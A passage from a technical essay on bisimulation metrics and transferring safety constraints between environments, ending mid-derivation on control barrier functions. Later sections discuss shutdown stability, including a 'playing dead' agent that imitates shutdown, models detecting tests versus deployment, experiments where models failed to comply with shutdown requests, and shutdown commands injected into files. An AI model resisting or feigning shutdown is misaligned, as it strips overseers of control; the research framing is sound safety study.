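The definition is circular, since d appears on both sides, but a computer can solve it in rounds. It starts with all distances at zero. After the first round, the distance between two states is c_R times their largest difference in immediate reward. Each later round adds one more step of lookahead. Every round multiplies the remaining error by at most c_T, so with c_T = 0.9 the error is below 1% of its original size after 44 rounds. The method is slow because each round requires solving a separate Wasserstein problem for every action and pair of states, which means up to 40,000 problems per round with 100 states and 4 actions.

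In return, the metric comes with a guarantee. If c_T is at least as large as the discount factor γ, then

|V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t) / c_R

where V*(s) is the optimal value of s, meaning the expected discounted reward from there under the best policy. The proof follows the same rounds as the computation. For any action, the immediate rewards of s and t differ by no more than the first term allows. The expected values of the next states differ by no more than the second term allows, because moving probability p from x to y changes an expected value by only p times the difference between the values of x and y. What holds for every action also holds for the best one.

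### The transfer algorithm

Many later papers set c_R = 1 and c_T = γ, so that the distance bounds the difference in value directly. Castro and Precup's algorithm computes the optimal values and actions of the small source task, and the distance from every source state s to every target state t. For each t, it picks the source state with the largest V*(s) − d(s, t) and uses that state's optimal action in t.

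The algorithm often picks a source state other than the nearest one. Suppose one source state has value 10 and distance 3 from t, and another has value 6 and distance 2. Copying the best action from the first guarantees a value of at least 7, while copying from the second guarantees only 4. *ExTra* (2019), a paper on exploration that builds on this algorithm, reports the same advantage over choosing by distance alone.

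In the experiments, the ordinary bisimulation metric was pessimistic. It overestimated the differences between states, which led to poor transfer. Variants that relaxed the comparison led to better choices of action. Transfer also worked better with temporally extended actions (short programs of many steps) than with single moves, probably because "walk to the door" has a similar effect in a small and a large room, while "move one cell left" covers a different share of each.

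Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the theoretical guarantee applies only to the source task's optimal policy and reflects the effect of a single step. In the example, the figure of 7 holds if the agent copies one action and then acts optimally in the target. Transfer involves copying action after action, so the figure doesn't hold there.

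### Equal reward, unequal cost

A delivery robot might end its shift by parking in an alcove or in front of a fire exit and staying there. Both spots are absorbing states, which means every action leads back to the same state. Neither earns reward, but blocking the exit has a safety cost of 1 per step, while parking in the alcove has a cost of 0.

With c_R = 0.1 and c_T = 0.9, the reward-based distance between the two spots satisfies

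d = 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × d, so d = 0

If the cost takes the place of the reward, the equation becomes

d = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × d, so d = 1

The computed distance approaches 1 over successive rounds, starting with 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271. According to *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021), the distance between two states can be at most c_R/(1 − c_T) times the range of rewards, and that maximum is also 1 here. The two parking spots are therefore as far apart as possible by this measure, although the other measure treats them as identical. With γ = 0.9, the robot in front of the exit accumulates a discounted cost of 10, which is the largest difference the bound d/c_R allows.

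The metric therefore preserves only the differences it measures. An engineer who used the reward-based distance to simplify the robot's map could merge the alcove and the fire exit into one state, and the bound on optimal reward would still hold. But the engineer could no longer express the constraint against blocking exits on the simplified map.

Conversely, if the company doubles the payment per delivery, the reward-based distance between the old and new environments may be large, but the cost-based distance is zero because neither the costs nor the dynamics have changed. The robot may need a new policy but can keep its safety rules. Combining reward and cost into one distance would hide this, and someone might then drop the rule about fire exits because the payment rose. It is better to compute the two distances separately and use only the cost-based one to decide whether the constraints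 still apply. The cost-based distance is reliable only if its cost function counts the harms that matter in the target environment.

### Why the distance is often too large

The maximum over actions includes actions that no sensible agent would take. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 60 m, and a collision has a cost of 1. A rule to brake at 60 m works on both the dry road and the wet one. But the metric also includes the action of not braking. After one second without braking, the gap is 40 m, which is enough to stop only on the dry road. The two roads are therefore some distance apart even at 60 m, because of an action that a driver following the rule never takes.

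A team that reused rules only below some threshold distance might wrongly drop this one, which still protects. Erring toward treating environments as different is cautious only if the fallback is stricter than the old rule, such as standing still. If the fallback is to drive without the rule, erring this way makes accidents more likely.

The metric also compares actions by their labels. Castro gives an example with two states, s and t, where the best action is a in s and b in t. With γ = 0.9, both states have an optimal value of 10K, where K is a reward, but the distance between them is also 10K. Increasing K can make this distance arbitrarily large while the optimal values remain equal.

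Castro accepts that worst-case comparisons are desirable for some purposes, such as guaranteeing safe behavior. This seems right for an agent that is still learning, because the guarantee has to cover every action it might try. The same comparison is needlessly strict for a finished policy that avoids most of the dangerous actions.

### Matching actions by their effects

Taylor, Precup and Panangaden, in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, addressed the problem of labels with the lax bisimulation metric. It first defines a distance between an action a in s and an action b in t:

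δ((s, a), (t, b)) = |r(s, a) − r(t, b)| + γ W_d(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, b))

Each action is then paired with the most similar action in the other state, and the distance between the states is the largest δ among these pairs, with matching done in both directions. In Castro's example, a from s pairs with b from t and the distance falls to 0. Taylor and colleagues prove that the lax distance still bounds the difference in optimal values, more tightly than the ordinary metric does. Castro and Precup's relaxed variants build on the lax distance and, as *ExTra* describes, come in an optimistic and a pessimistic version.

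Suppose a technician swaps two wires in a chemical plant, so that the command that used to open a valve now closes it, and the command that used to close it now opens it. The lax distance between the old and new plants is 0, because for every old command there is a new one with the same effect. But the rule "never send command b when the tank is full" now forbids the safe command and permits the dangerous one. A lax distance of 0 shows that an equivalent constraint exists in the target, but someone still has to translate the rule along with the actions.

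The lax metric also remains pessimistic about bad actions. If the new plant has an extra command that vents gas into the control room, nothing in the old plant matches it, so the distance rises sharply even if the operating policy never uses the command. This is a false alarm for someone reusing the policy, but it is useful to someone checking whether the old rules are sufficient, since none of them mentions the new command.

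### Small distances and unsafe policies

The bounds so far concern optimal values, but a real system seldom follows an optimal policy. *MICo* (Castro, Kastner and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample to extending these bounds to other policies. Two states, x and y, have a bisimulation distance of 1/(1 − γ), but under a policy that always chooses b in x and a in y, their values differ by k/(1 − γ), where k is a reward in the example. With γ = 0.9 and k = 100, the distance is 10 and the difference in value is 1,000.

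The gap can arise even at a distance of zero. Suppose two level crossings differ only in the color of their barriers, one red and one yellow. At both, waiting for the barrier has a cost of 0 and driving around it has a cost of 1. The crossings are bisimilar whichever signal one measures, and the rule "wait at the barrier" applies at both. But a driving policy trained on images that show only red barriers might wait at the red one and drive around the yellow one.

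A claim that a particular policy is safe therefore needs evidence that the constraint still fits the target environment and evidence that the policy still follows it there. A small cost-based distance provides only the first, so the argument "the policy is safe in x, and y is close to x, so the policy is safe in y" is invalid. A small distance does imply that the lowest achievable cost is similar in both states. If safe behavior is possible in x, behavior that is nearly as safe is possible in y, but an agent still has to find it.

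### Distances for one policy

Castro's answer is to compare states under the policy of interest. On-policy bisimulation replaces the reward of each action with the policy's average reward, and the next-state distribution of each action with the policy's overall one:

d_π(s, t) = |r_π(s) − r_π(t)| + γ W(P_π(· | s), P_π(· | t))

Here the Wasserstein distance uses d_π itself to measure how far probability moves. There is no maximum over actions, so actions the policy never takes don't count, and action labels don't matter either. The distance bounds the difference in the policy's own value, |V_π(s) − V_π(t)|, which is the kind of guarantee a claim about one policy needs. At the level crossings, an on-policy distance with cost as the signal would be positive, revealing the violation.

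Ordinary bisimilarity and on-policy bisimilarity do not imply each other, as *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains. The crossings are bisimilar but not on-policy bisimilar. The reverse is also possible. Suppose one state offers actions with costs of 0 and 2, and another offers two actions that each have a cost of 1. A policy that chooses at random has an average cost of 1 in both states, so the on-policy distance is 0 if the next states match, even though a cost of 2 is possible only in the first state. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) changes the reward term so that the metric can separate some cases that the conventional on-policy version cannot.

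*Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* warns that the policy itself limits how large an on-policy distance can become, so a policy that hardly ever earns reward makes all states look alike. When cost replaces reward as the signal, the safest policies have this problem. If a robot never goes near the stairs, and would back away if it started on the top step, its cost is 0 wherever it starts. The on-policy distance between the top step and the middle of the room is then also 0. That is correct for this policy, but it becomes misleading as soon as someone retrains the robot, and it can't be used to work out where a constraint is needed.

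To compute an on-policy distance between two environments, a team needs to know where the policy leads in the target environment and what costs it incurs there, but with that information it could estimate the policy's total cost directly, without the distance. The distance is still useful for comparing many candidate environments or finding which states cause the difference, but it doesn't replace testing.

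### A cheaper metric with a blind spot

Computing any of these metrics exactly is impractical for large problems. Castro, Kastner and colleagues therefore proposed MICo, short for "matching under independent couplings". It also follows one policy, but it replaces the Wasserstein problem with a simple average. One next state x′ comes from x, another next state y′ comes independently from y, and

U_π(x, y) = |r_π(x) − r_π(y)| + γ E[U_π(x′, y′)]

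An agent can learn MICo from samples of its own experience, without a model of the environment. For n states, the computation needed to find it exactly grows roughly with n⁴, compared in practice with n⁵ times the number of actions for the ordinary metric. MICo still bounds the difference in the policy's value between two states. Using it to shape what neural networks learn about their environments improved a range of agents across 60 Atari games.

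The tradeoff is that a state can be at a positive distance from itself. In one of the paper's examples, state x earns a reward of 1 and then either stays in x or moves to y, with equal probability, while y earns nothing forever. The distance from x to y is about 1.82, and the distance from x to x is about 1.06. The second distance is positive because MICo compares two independent runs, which can diverge even when they start from the same state. A team using MICo to detect a changed environment would therefore get an alarm from an exact copy of the old one unless it first subtracted the distance that chance alone produces.

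The neural networks learn a reduced distance, which subtracts half of each state's distance to itself. In the example, the reduced distance between x and y is 1.29, but their values differ by 1.8, so the bound no longer holds. In tests on randomly generated MDPs, the reduced distance exceeded the difference in value on average. That is good enough for training a game-playing agent, but a safety guarantee has to hold in the worst case, and the states where the bound fails could be the dangerous ones.

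### The generalized metric between environments

The original metric compares states within one MDP. To compare two environments, early work pooled their states into one large MDP. In the pooled model the two environments never share a next state, so a simple measure of overlap between their probabilities shows the maximum difference even if they are identical. Tao and colleagues instead define the distance directly between a state s of the first environment and a state s′ of the second:

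d₁₂(s, s′) = maxₐ [ |R₁(s, a) − R₂(s′, a)| + γ W(P₁(· | s, a), P₂(· | s′, a); d₁₂) ]

This also reduces the work. For two environments with 100 states each, the computer has to compare 10,000 pairs of states and not 40,000.

Tao and colleagues prove three properties of the distance. It is symmetric, so the order of the environments doesn't matter. It also obeys a triangle inequality across environments. For example, if matching states are at most 0.02 apart between a simulator and a test track, and at most 0.03 apart between the test track and the road, they are at most 0.05 apart between the simulator and the road. Finally, if two environments have the same states, the differences in their rewards and transition probabilities set an upper bound on the distance between each state and its counterpart. This bound is zero when the environments are identical.

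The triangle inequality is useful for safety work because engineers often move a system through several stages and can't compare the first with the last directly. Symmetry is less useful because the distance between the wet road and the dry one is the same in both directions, even though moving a braking rule from wet to dry is wasteful and moving one from dry to wet is dangerous. A symmetric metric can show that something has changed, but not whether the change has made the old rule too strict or too weak.

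The main application is a bound on what a transferred policy loses. Let f assign a source state to each target state, so that the agent in s′ acts as the policy would in f(s′). Then

loss in target ≤ [ 2 · max d₁₂(f(s′), s′) + (1 + γ) · loss in source ] / (1 − γ)

where each loss is the largest shortfall from the optimal value in any state. Unlike Castro and Precup's guarantee, this covers an agent that keeps following the transferred policy, and the policy needn't be optimal in the source.

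With cost in place of reward, "loss" means the cost above the lowest achievable. If γ = 0.9, the largest distance is 0.01 and the policy's excess cost in the source is 0.05, the bound on its excess cost in the target is 0.2 + 0.95 = 1.15. The 0.95 comes from the policy's excess cost in the source, so a policy that accepts a little risk to get its work done can have a weak guarantee even in a nearly identical environment. For costs between 0 and 1 per step, the worst possible total is 10, so the bound rules out the worst outcomes but falls far short of guaranteeing no violations.

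The bound quickly becomes useless if a team relies on the third property instead of computing the Wasserstein distances. Suppose the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are the same in both environments, but 1% of the transition probability differs. With γ = 0.9, the third property limits the distance to 0.9, so the bound allows a policy that is optimal in the source to lose up to 18 in the target. The maximum possible loss is 10, so this bound is uninformative. With γ = 0.5, the same 1% gives a bound of 0.08 out of a possible 2. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their results become infinite as γ approaches 1, which is a serious limitation where harm may come long after the action that caused it.

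### Tests of the generalized metric

Tao and colleagues tested the bound on random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions, running 100 trials for each of nine discount factors from 0.1 to 0.9. The bound held in every trial, whereas an earlier measure of distance between MDPs was sometimes lower than the actual loss. Tao, Xu and You (2025) extended this work in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, using the lax way of matching actions so that the two environments can have different sets of actions. This made the bound tighter. They also found that twice the largest distance, without the division by 1 − γ, covered the loss in every trial. At γ = 0.9 this would make the bound ten times smaller, but so far it has not been proved. Random MDPs are a mild test of safety because they are not designed to include rare disasters.

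The extension includes a more realistic application, in which the researchers collected data from a real wireless network serving a camera, a gaming laptop and a smartphone, and built hundreds of candidate simulators. They used the metric to select the simulators that most resembled the real network, so that an agent trained in them would perform well after deployment. This may be the best use of such a distance, because ranking simulators works even when the bound is loose, as long as smaller distances go with better transfer.

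Estimating the distance from samples takes a lot of data, however. For 20 states, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible distance is 10. According to the formula in both papers, about six million samples of every action in every state are enough to be 95% sure that the estimate is within 1 of the true distance. Real estimates may need far fewer, but it is impractical to collect millions of samples of dangerous events, such as a car skidding toward a wall.

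The practical algorithm leaves out target states with too few samples. This is reasonable for average performance in a wireless network, but for safety it removes the wrong states, because a properly working system rarely visits states near an accident. Two environments could then seem almost identical because the comparison left out the states where they differ. A team using the algorithm to decide about a constraint would at least have to list the excluded states and treat the constraint as untested there.

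### Metrics built on safety cost

Few behavioral metrics use safety cost. Tao and colleagues list many applications of behavioral metrics, from exploration to grouping similar states, but cite only one paper on safe reinforcement learning. In that paper, Wang, Cheng and Wang (2025) use bisimulation metrics to learn from images under constraints.

A second example is SAIR (Safety-Aware Invariant Representations), by Lesy, Troch and colleagues. It trains an agent on camera images and uses bisimulation to give behaviorally equivalent scenes the same internal description, while accounting for a separate safety cost. The researchers tested it on their own version of Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. In their version, the colors of the goal, the hazards and other objects can change at every step, and videos can play in the background. SAIR outperformed existing safe-learning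 methods when these distractions kept changing.

The distractions that Lesy and colleagues describe change only appearances, and a hazard is just as dangerous in blue as in red. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent wrongly drops a constraint when a scene looks different, an error that causal state abstractions also aim to prevent. A test of the opposite error would keep the colors but reduce the floor's friction, so that the robot needs more room to stop. An agent with a good cost-based metric should then treat the scenes as different even though they look familiar.

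One reason for the shortage may be that cost is harder to learn from than reward. Cen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility Consistent Representation Learning for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that constraint signals are sparse, which makes safety harder to estimate. In most recorded steps nothing goes wrong and the cost is 0, so a cost-based distance learned from such data will be close to 0 almost everywhere, even between safe states and dangerous ones where no accident was recorded. Cen and colleagues therefore train the agent's internal description of the environment with objectives that reflect feasibility, meaning whether the agent can still satisfy the constraint from a given state. This is similar to whether the state lies outside the backward reachable tube. A distance based on the margin to the tube would vary between safe states and so provide a signal before any accident,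 although a team would have to estimate the tube again for the target environment.

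## Shutdown behavior relied on in a slightly different environment

Many safety rules rely on people being able to switch the system off if the rule fails. This fallback is itself an inherited constraint when the only evidence for it comes from tests. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) examines whether an agent that doesn't resist shutdown in one Markov decision process (MDP) will also accept it in a similar one.

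Gunter and colleagues focus on shutdown because an agent that is off can't pursue anything, so nearly any agent that seeks power has a reason to avoid it. An agent that seeks power in other ways but accepts shutdown would probably do limited damage, since its operators could stop it once they noticed. The researchers prove one theorem about agents that nearly maximize a known reward and another about fixed policies such as language models. They also construct a case in which an arbitrarily small change to the environment destroys safety.

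### Time to shutdown

In the model, the designers choose a set of absorbing states, S_safe, that count as safe. The set might contain only "powered off", or it might also include states in which the agent has handed control to people for the rest of the run. The designers can exclude shutdowns that come too late or that follow the creation of remote subagents.

A policy is ε-optimal if its value in every state is less than ε below the best achievable value. An MDP is (N, ε)-safe if every ε-optimal policy reaches S_safe within N steps on average, wherever it starts. Being (N, ε)-safe is a property of the environment and its reward, so it covers any agent whose policy is ε-optimal.

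Suppose a machine loses 1 point per step until it is off, earns 0 afterward, and can press its own off button at any step. With γ = 0.9, pressing at once has a value of −1. Pressing with probability p at each step has a value of

V = −1 / (1 − 0.9(1 − p))

With ε = 1, the value must be above −2, so p must be above 4/9 and the machine shuts down within 2.25 steps on average. With ε = 8, p can be as low as about 1/81, so shutdown can take about 81 steps on average. With ε above 9, even a machine that never presses the button counts as near-optimal, so no N exists. The definition therefore works only if the reward favors shutdown by a clear margin. An agent that loses points until it is off is safe but not very useful, because it shuts down before doing any work. The definition also covers more useful agents, such as one that earns a reward for finishing a job and then switches itself off.

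### The stability theorem

To compare environments, Gunter and colleagues start from the bisimulation distance d′ between a state of one MDP and a state of the other. They combine these distances into a Hausdorff distance:

d_H(M, M′) = max { max_s min_s′ d′(s, s′), max_s′ min_s d′(s, s′) }

d_H is the largest distance between any state and its nearest counterpart in the other environment. It includes states from both environments because the target may contain a state unlike any in the source. If every source state has a counterpart within 0.03, but the target has an extra state whose nearest counterpart is 0.4 away, d_H is 0.4. The environments can have different numbers of states.

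The theorem starts from an environment M that is (N, ε)-safe. It states that there is some δ between 0 and 1, which depends on M, such that a changed environment M′ is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe if

d_H(M, M′) < δ, and

every state outside S′_safe is more than √δ away from every state inside it.

The limit on d_H keeps the overall change small. The other condition, isolation, rules out states in M′ that behave almost like shutdown but allow escape. Under both conditions, agents within ε/2 of the optimum need at most one extra step on average to shut down. The margin is ε/2 because a policy can be somewhat further from optimal in the source than in the target, and the source's safety covers only policies within ε of optimal.

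The square root arises because the Wasserstein distance weights the probability moved by how far it moves. If two matching states are less than δ apart, their next-state distributions are at most roughly δ apart. Moving an amount p of probability between states that are √δ apart adds at least p√δ to this distance. So p√δ is at most about δ, and p is at most about √δ. With δ = 0.0001, for example, no transition probability can change by more than about 0.01. Without isolation, a lot of probability could move from true shutdown to a close imitation with little change in the distance.

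### Playing dead

Suppose the machine that finishes a job and switches itself off gets new firmware. The off button now puts it into hibernation, where it stays still but can choose an action that wakes it with probability 0.001 per step and earns a reward of 0.001. In true shutdown, the reward is 0 and nothing ever changes.

With c_R = 0.1, c_T = 0.9 and a distance of 1 between true shutdown and the state in which the machine wakes, the distance d between hibernation and true shutdown satisfies

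d = 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × (0.999 d + 0.001 × 1)

d = 0.001 / 0.1009 ≈ 0.0099

The two states are almost identical on a scale from 0 to 1, but the machine wakes after 1,000 steps on average and has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of still being asleep after 10,000 steps.

Gunter and colleagues call this "playing dead". In their construction, every route that used to end in true shutdown now ends in the imitation, so no near-optimal policy reaches S′_safe. Until the button is pressed, the agent behaves as it did before the change. The average time to shutdown rises from at most N to infinity. Lowering the waking probability makes the environments even more similar but doesn't restore safety.

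The theorem correctly excludes this case. For it to apply, δ would have to be larger than 0.0099, the distance from hibernation to its nearest counterpart in the source. True shutdown would then have to be isolated by about 0.1, but hibernation is only a tenth of that distance from it.

The distance is small because the metric discounts later differences. With c_T = 0.9, a difference 44 steps from now has less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one, and a difference 1,000 steps from now has a weight of about 10⁻⁴⁶. The metric therefore reflects little more than the chance of waking within roughly the first ten steps, which is about 1%.

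An evaluator can look further ahead by choosing a c_T larger than the agent's own discount factor, which the definition allows. With c_R set to 1 − c_T, the distance between hibernation and shutdown rises to 0.09 at c_T = 0.99, 0.50 at 0.999 and 0.91 at 0.9999. But the computation takes longer, because reducing the error to 1% at c_T = 0.999 takes about 4,600 rounds instead of 44.

Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, study a distance without discounting, for systems that have labels instead of rewards and no choice of actions. The distance between two states is the lowest probability, over all ways of running them side by side, that they ever reach states with different labels. If the labels are "still" and "moving", hibernation is at distance 1 from true shutdown, however rarely the machine wakes.

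However, a tiny change in the transition probabilities can make this distance jump. The distance is 0 if the waking probability is exactly zero but 1 if it is one in a billion, and no realistic amount of data can distinguish these cases. In one of Fatmi and colleagues' examples, two pairs of states each start at a distance of 0.05. After an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities, one distance grows in proportion to the change and the other jumps to 1. They give an exact test for which pairs can jump, which adds only a modest amount of computation. A team with an estimated model should trust a small undiscounted distance only if this test rules out a jump for that pair.

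Watching the machine is a slow alternative. If it wakes with probability 0.001 per step, it will stay inactive throughout a 100-step check 90% of the time. Ruling out that probability with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 steps without waking, and ruling out one in a million takes about three million. Checking whether the power is physically disconnected is much quicker, but it requires knowing what counts as true shutdown in the new environment. The isolation condition requires the same knowledge, because checking the distance to S′_safe requires a list of the states in it.

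### Limits of the near-optimal case

The theorem doesn't give a value for δ, and Gunter and colleagues warn that it may be extremely small. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of shutting down at each step, so it takes 100 steps on average (N = 100). To keep the average at or below 101, this chance can't fall below 1/101, or 0.9901%, which is a change in probability of about 0.0001. The proof limits changes in probability only to √δ, so it guarantees this only if δ is about 10⁻⁸ or smaller. The proof also needs δ to be less than half the smallest distance between any two source states that aren't exactly bisimilar. A single pair of nearly identical states can therefore make the permitted change tiny, even if those states are far from the off switch.

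Checking the condition also takes a lot of computing time. Doubling the number of states in both environments multiplies the worst-case time by more than 32 when transitions are random, but only by 4 when they are deterministic. The theorem assumes that both environments have the same actions. The extension by Tao and colleagues allows different actions, but it bounds lost reward, so someone would still have to prove a corresponding result about time to shutdown.

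Even when the condition is satisfied, the agent may be less safe than an operator wants. An agent that fights its operators for 50 steps and then shuts down is safe by this definition if N is 100. Adding a 1/N chance of shutdown to every step also makes any environment safe by this definition when N is large. If N is 1,000,000, this change is tiny, and the agent could do a great deal of harm before the million steps are up. Gunter and colleagues point to a stricter standard by Carey and Everitt, "shutdown instructability", which requires that the agent always shuts down on request, that it ensures a request comes whenever continuing would do harm, and that shutting down is itself harmless. Only the last requirement can be built into S_safe.

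Goal misgeneralization is a more basic problem. An agent may learn a goal that matches the reward during training but differs from it elsewhere. For example, an agent that always found the off button under a green light might have learned to go to green lights. In a building with the lights in other places, it would no longer be near-optimal for the known reward. The theorem wouldn't apply, because it requires near-optimality in the target environment, which good results in the source environment don't establish. Evidence of near-optimality in the target environment is hard to obtain outside constrained settings such as board games, where Gunter and colleagues think near-optimal agents may be achievable.

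### A fixed policy on an embedding space

The other theorem doesn't assume near-optimality and covers one fixed policy, such as a language model. Each state contains an embedding, which is the list of numbers that represents the model's input at one of its layers, plus facts about the world that the model can't see. The actions are the tokens the model can emit. Safety is now the probability of ever reaching S_safe, so a model with a tiny chance of bad output doesn't automatically count as unsafe.

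Gunter and colleagues measure a change in the environment as

‖δM‖ = ½ · |S| · b · (total movement of the embeddings) + (total change in the transition probabilities)

Here |S| is the number of states, and b caps how fast the model's action probabilities can change as an embedding moves. For small enough changes, the loss in the probability of shutdown is less than B · ‖δM‖, where

B = |S_safe| · 1/(1 − λ) · (1 + 1/(1 − λ))

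The number λ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the states from which the agent can still reach shutdown. It is close to 1 if the agent can stay in those states for a long time. With one safe state, B is 110 for λ = 0.9 and 10,100 for λ = 0.99, so slow shutdown makes the guarantee much weaker.

The cap b is necessary because a policy without one could output "stop" at one point in the embedding space and "continue" at a point arbitrarily close to it. Gunter and colleagues argue that language models have such a cap, as do models trained by backpropagation in general. Later work supports this claim with qualifications. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), self-attention, the central operation in language models, has a cap within any bounded region but not over all possible inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues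 that real inputs are bounded because they are finite, but its cap grows with the square root of the input's length. An agent whose history grows from 100 to 10,000 tokens would have a cap ten times higher.

The size of the cap matters more than its existence. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained language models while keeping a proven cap on their sensitivity. A model with 145 million parameters and a cap below 10 predicted 21% of tokens correctly. Matching the ordinary baseline's 39.4% required a cap of 10²⁶⁴. This is a worst-case figure for a whole network under a different measure of size, so it isn't the b in the theorem. The model's internal values also suggested that the model operated far from the worst case. Gunter and colleagues also hold that engineers can compute the largest gradient efficiently, but Newhouse and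 colleagues note that finding the exact cap is computationally hard and that researchers settle for looser ones.

Even with a modest b, the theorem's guarantee covers only tiny changes. With 1,000 states, b = 1, λ = 0.9 and unchanged transition probabilities, it guarantees a loss of at most one percentage point only if the embeddings move by less than 2 × 10⁻⁷ in total. That is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ each, which is below the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic for numbers near 1. The theorem also assumes that shutdown stays absorbing. If a fault gives the off state a 0.1% chance per step of restarting, the transition probabilities change by only 0.002 in total, but the off state is no longer a true shutdown state.

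### Similar inputs and different behavior

Testing a model on inputs that closely resemble those in deployment may not meet the condition, because two prompts that mean nearly the same to a person can have embeddings far enough apart to make the bound useless. Gunter and colleagues expect this to get worse as models improve, because a more capable model can better distinguish tests from real use, and its embeddings will reflect the difference. They add that a team can at least measure the distance between embeddings directly.

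Such gaps exist between test and deployment contexts. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of 35 models to tell the two apart. The classifiers typically worked best on a layer just before the middle of the network, close to the middle layers from which Gunter and colleagues suggest taking the embeddings. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found that standard classifiers of this kind mostly detect format, and that they label as tests over 94% of deployment requests that look like benchmark questions. The cause of the gap doesn't matter for the theorem. A superficial change in format also moves the embeddings, so it weakens the guarantee even if the model would behave the same.

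Experiments show that rewording a model's instructions can greatly change how often it complies with a shutdown. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through math problems until a message warned that its next request would shut the machine down. It complied at once in 7% of 1,000 runs. Compliance rose to 84% when the instructions warned it in advance and told it to allow the shutdown, and to 100% when they stated that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. The researchers attribute the earlier failures to ambiguous instructions rather than a drive to survive. The rewording also changed what the instructions meant, so the results don't isolate the effect of paraphrasing. Still, a team that tested only the final instructions could easily overestimate compliance under the original ones.

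In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven recent models by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work. The models could check a signature to confirm that a request came from the operator. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 0.9% of tests on one set of programming tasks and in 11.7% on a set of command-line tasks. The two sets used different interfaces and scoring rules, so the tasks alone may not explain the gap. Within the command-line set, though, Qwen's failure rate fell from 21.6% for requests near the start of a recording to 2.9% for those near the end. The tests recorded only the model's reply, and as Biyani and colleagues note, a reply that agrees to terminate doesn't establish that the process stays off. The tests therefore couldn't have caught a system that agreed to shut down but then kept running or restarted.

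Without the signature check, the failure rate on the command-line tasks rose from 0% to 23% for another model, Fable 5. Some of these refusals may be reasonable, because an unsigned request could come from an attacker. When the researchers hid a shutdown request in files and query results that the agents read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none. "Stop when told to" is a sound rule where only operators can write to the agent. Where strangers can too, the agent should still obey its real operator but not every request it receives.

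## A collision barrier designed on a simple model and enforced on a quadrotor

The theorem about shutdown either applies to a new environment or gives no guarantee there, but engineers can tighten a collision rule by as much as the new dynamics require, as the car's designers did when they replaced 25 m with 50 m. Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues (2026) propose a general method for this in *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems*. They take a collision rule designed for a moving point and enforce it on a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors.

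The moving point is a double integrator, a model that can immediately accelerate in any direction. Six numbers describe its state, three for position and three for velocity. A quadrotor needs twelve, because its state also includes its orientation and how fast it is rotating. Its rotors push only along one axis of its body, so it has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. A rule that is easy to derive for the point may therefore require a maneuver that the quadrotor can't perform in time.

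### A limit on the speed of approach

The rule takes the form of a control barrier function, which gives each state x a score b(x). The safe set contains the states with b(x) ≥ 0. From each state, the system must have some input u for which

ḃ(x, u) ≥ −c_b · b(x)

where ḃ is the rate at which the score changes. The score can fall by at most a fixed fraction of its current value per second, so it approaches zero ever more slowly and never becomes negative. The general definition allows other increasing functions in place of c_b · b.

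If the controller could set a car's speed directly, b could be the gap to the obstacle, and the condition would become v ≤ c_b · gap. With c_b = 0.4 per second, the car may travel at 20 m/s when it is 50 m away and at 10 m/s when it is 25 m away. Real cars need time to slow down, and following this limit from 20 m/s takes a deceleration of 0.4 × 20 = 8 m/s², which is just possible on the dry road but not on the wet one. Halving c_b to 0.2 makes the limit feasible in the rain, and the car then starts slowing at 100 m. Each of these starting distances is twice the shortest stopping distance on the same road, because a car that follows the limit brakes less hard as it gets closer.

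A safety filter can enforce this condition by checking each input the main controller proposes. If an input violates the condition, the filter replaces it with the nearest input that satisfies it. Finding the replacement is a small optimization problem that a computer can solve in real time.

### Pairing the quadrotor with the point

To move the barrier to the quadrotor, Bousias and colleagues need a measure of how badly the two systems match. They use a simulation function V(x₁, x₂), where x₁ is a state of the point and x₂ a state of the quadrotor. A small V must guarantee that the two positions are close. There must also be an interface, a formula that chooses the point's input from the quadrotor's so that the mismatch shrinks at a rate of at least c_V:

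V̇ ≤ −c_V · V

The witness map Π(x₂) then selects the state of the point that best matches the quadrotor's current state, meaning the x₁ with the smallest V. The transferred barrier is

b₂(x₂) = b₁(Π(x₂)) − φ(V)

where b₁ is the point's barrier and φ is a margin that is zero at V = 0 and grows with the mismatch. If the witness has a score of 5 and the margin is 2, the quadrotor's score is 3. If the mismatch grows until the margin is 6, the score is −1, and the quadrotor is outside its safe set even though the point would be safe in the matching state.

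### How the margin has to grow

The margin must be chosen so that b₂ is itself a barrier. Writing s for the mismatch, the rate of change of b₂ is the rate of change of b₁ minus φ′(s) · ṡ. The barrier b₁ falls no faster than c_b · b₁, plus an allowance r(s) for any remaining difference between the two systems' dynamics. The mismatch shrinks at least as fast as c_V · s, which makes the margin smaller and so raises b₂. Together these give

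ḃ₂ ≥ −c_b · b₁ + c_V · s · φ′(s) − r(s)

By definition b₁ = b₂ + φ(s), so

ḃ₂ ≥ −c_b · b₂ + [c_V · s · φ′(s) − c_b · φ(s) − r(s)]

This is the barrier condition for b₂ as long as the bracket isn't negative:

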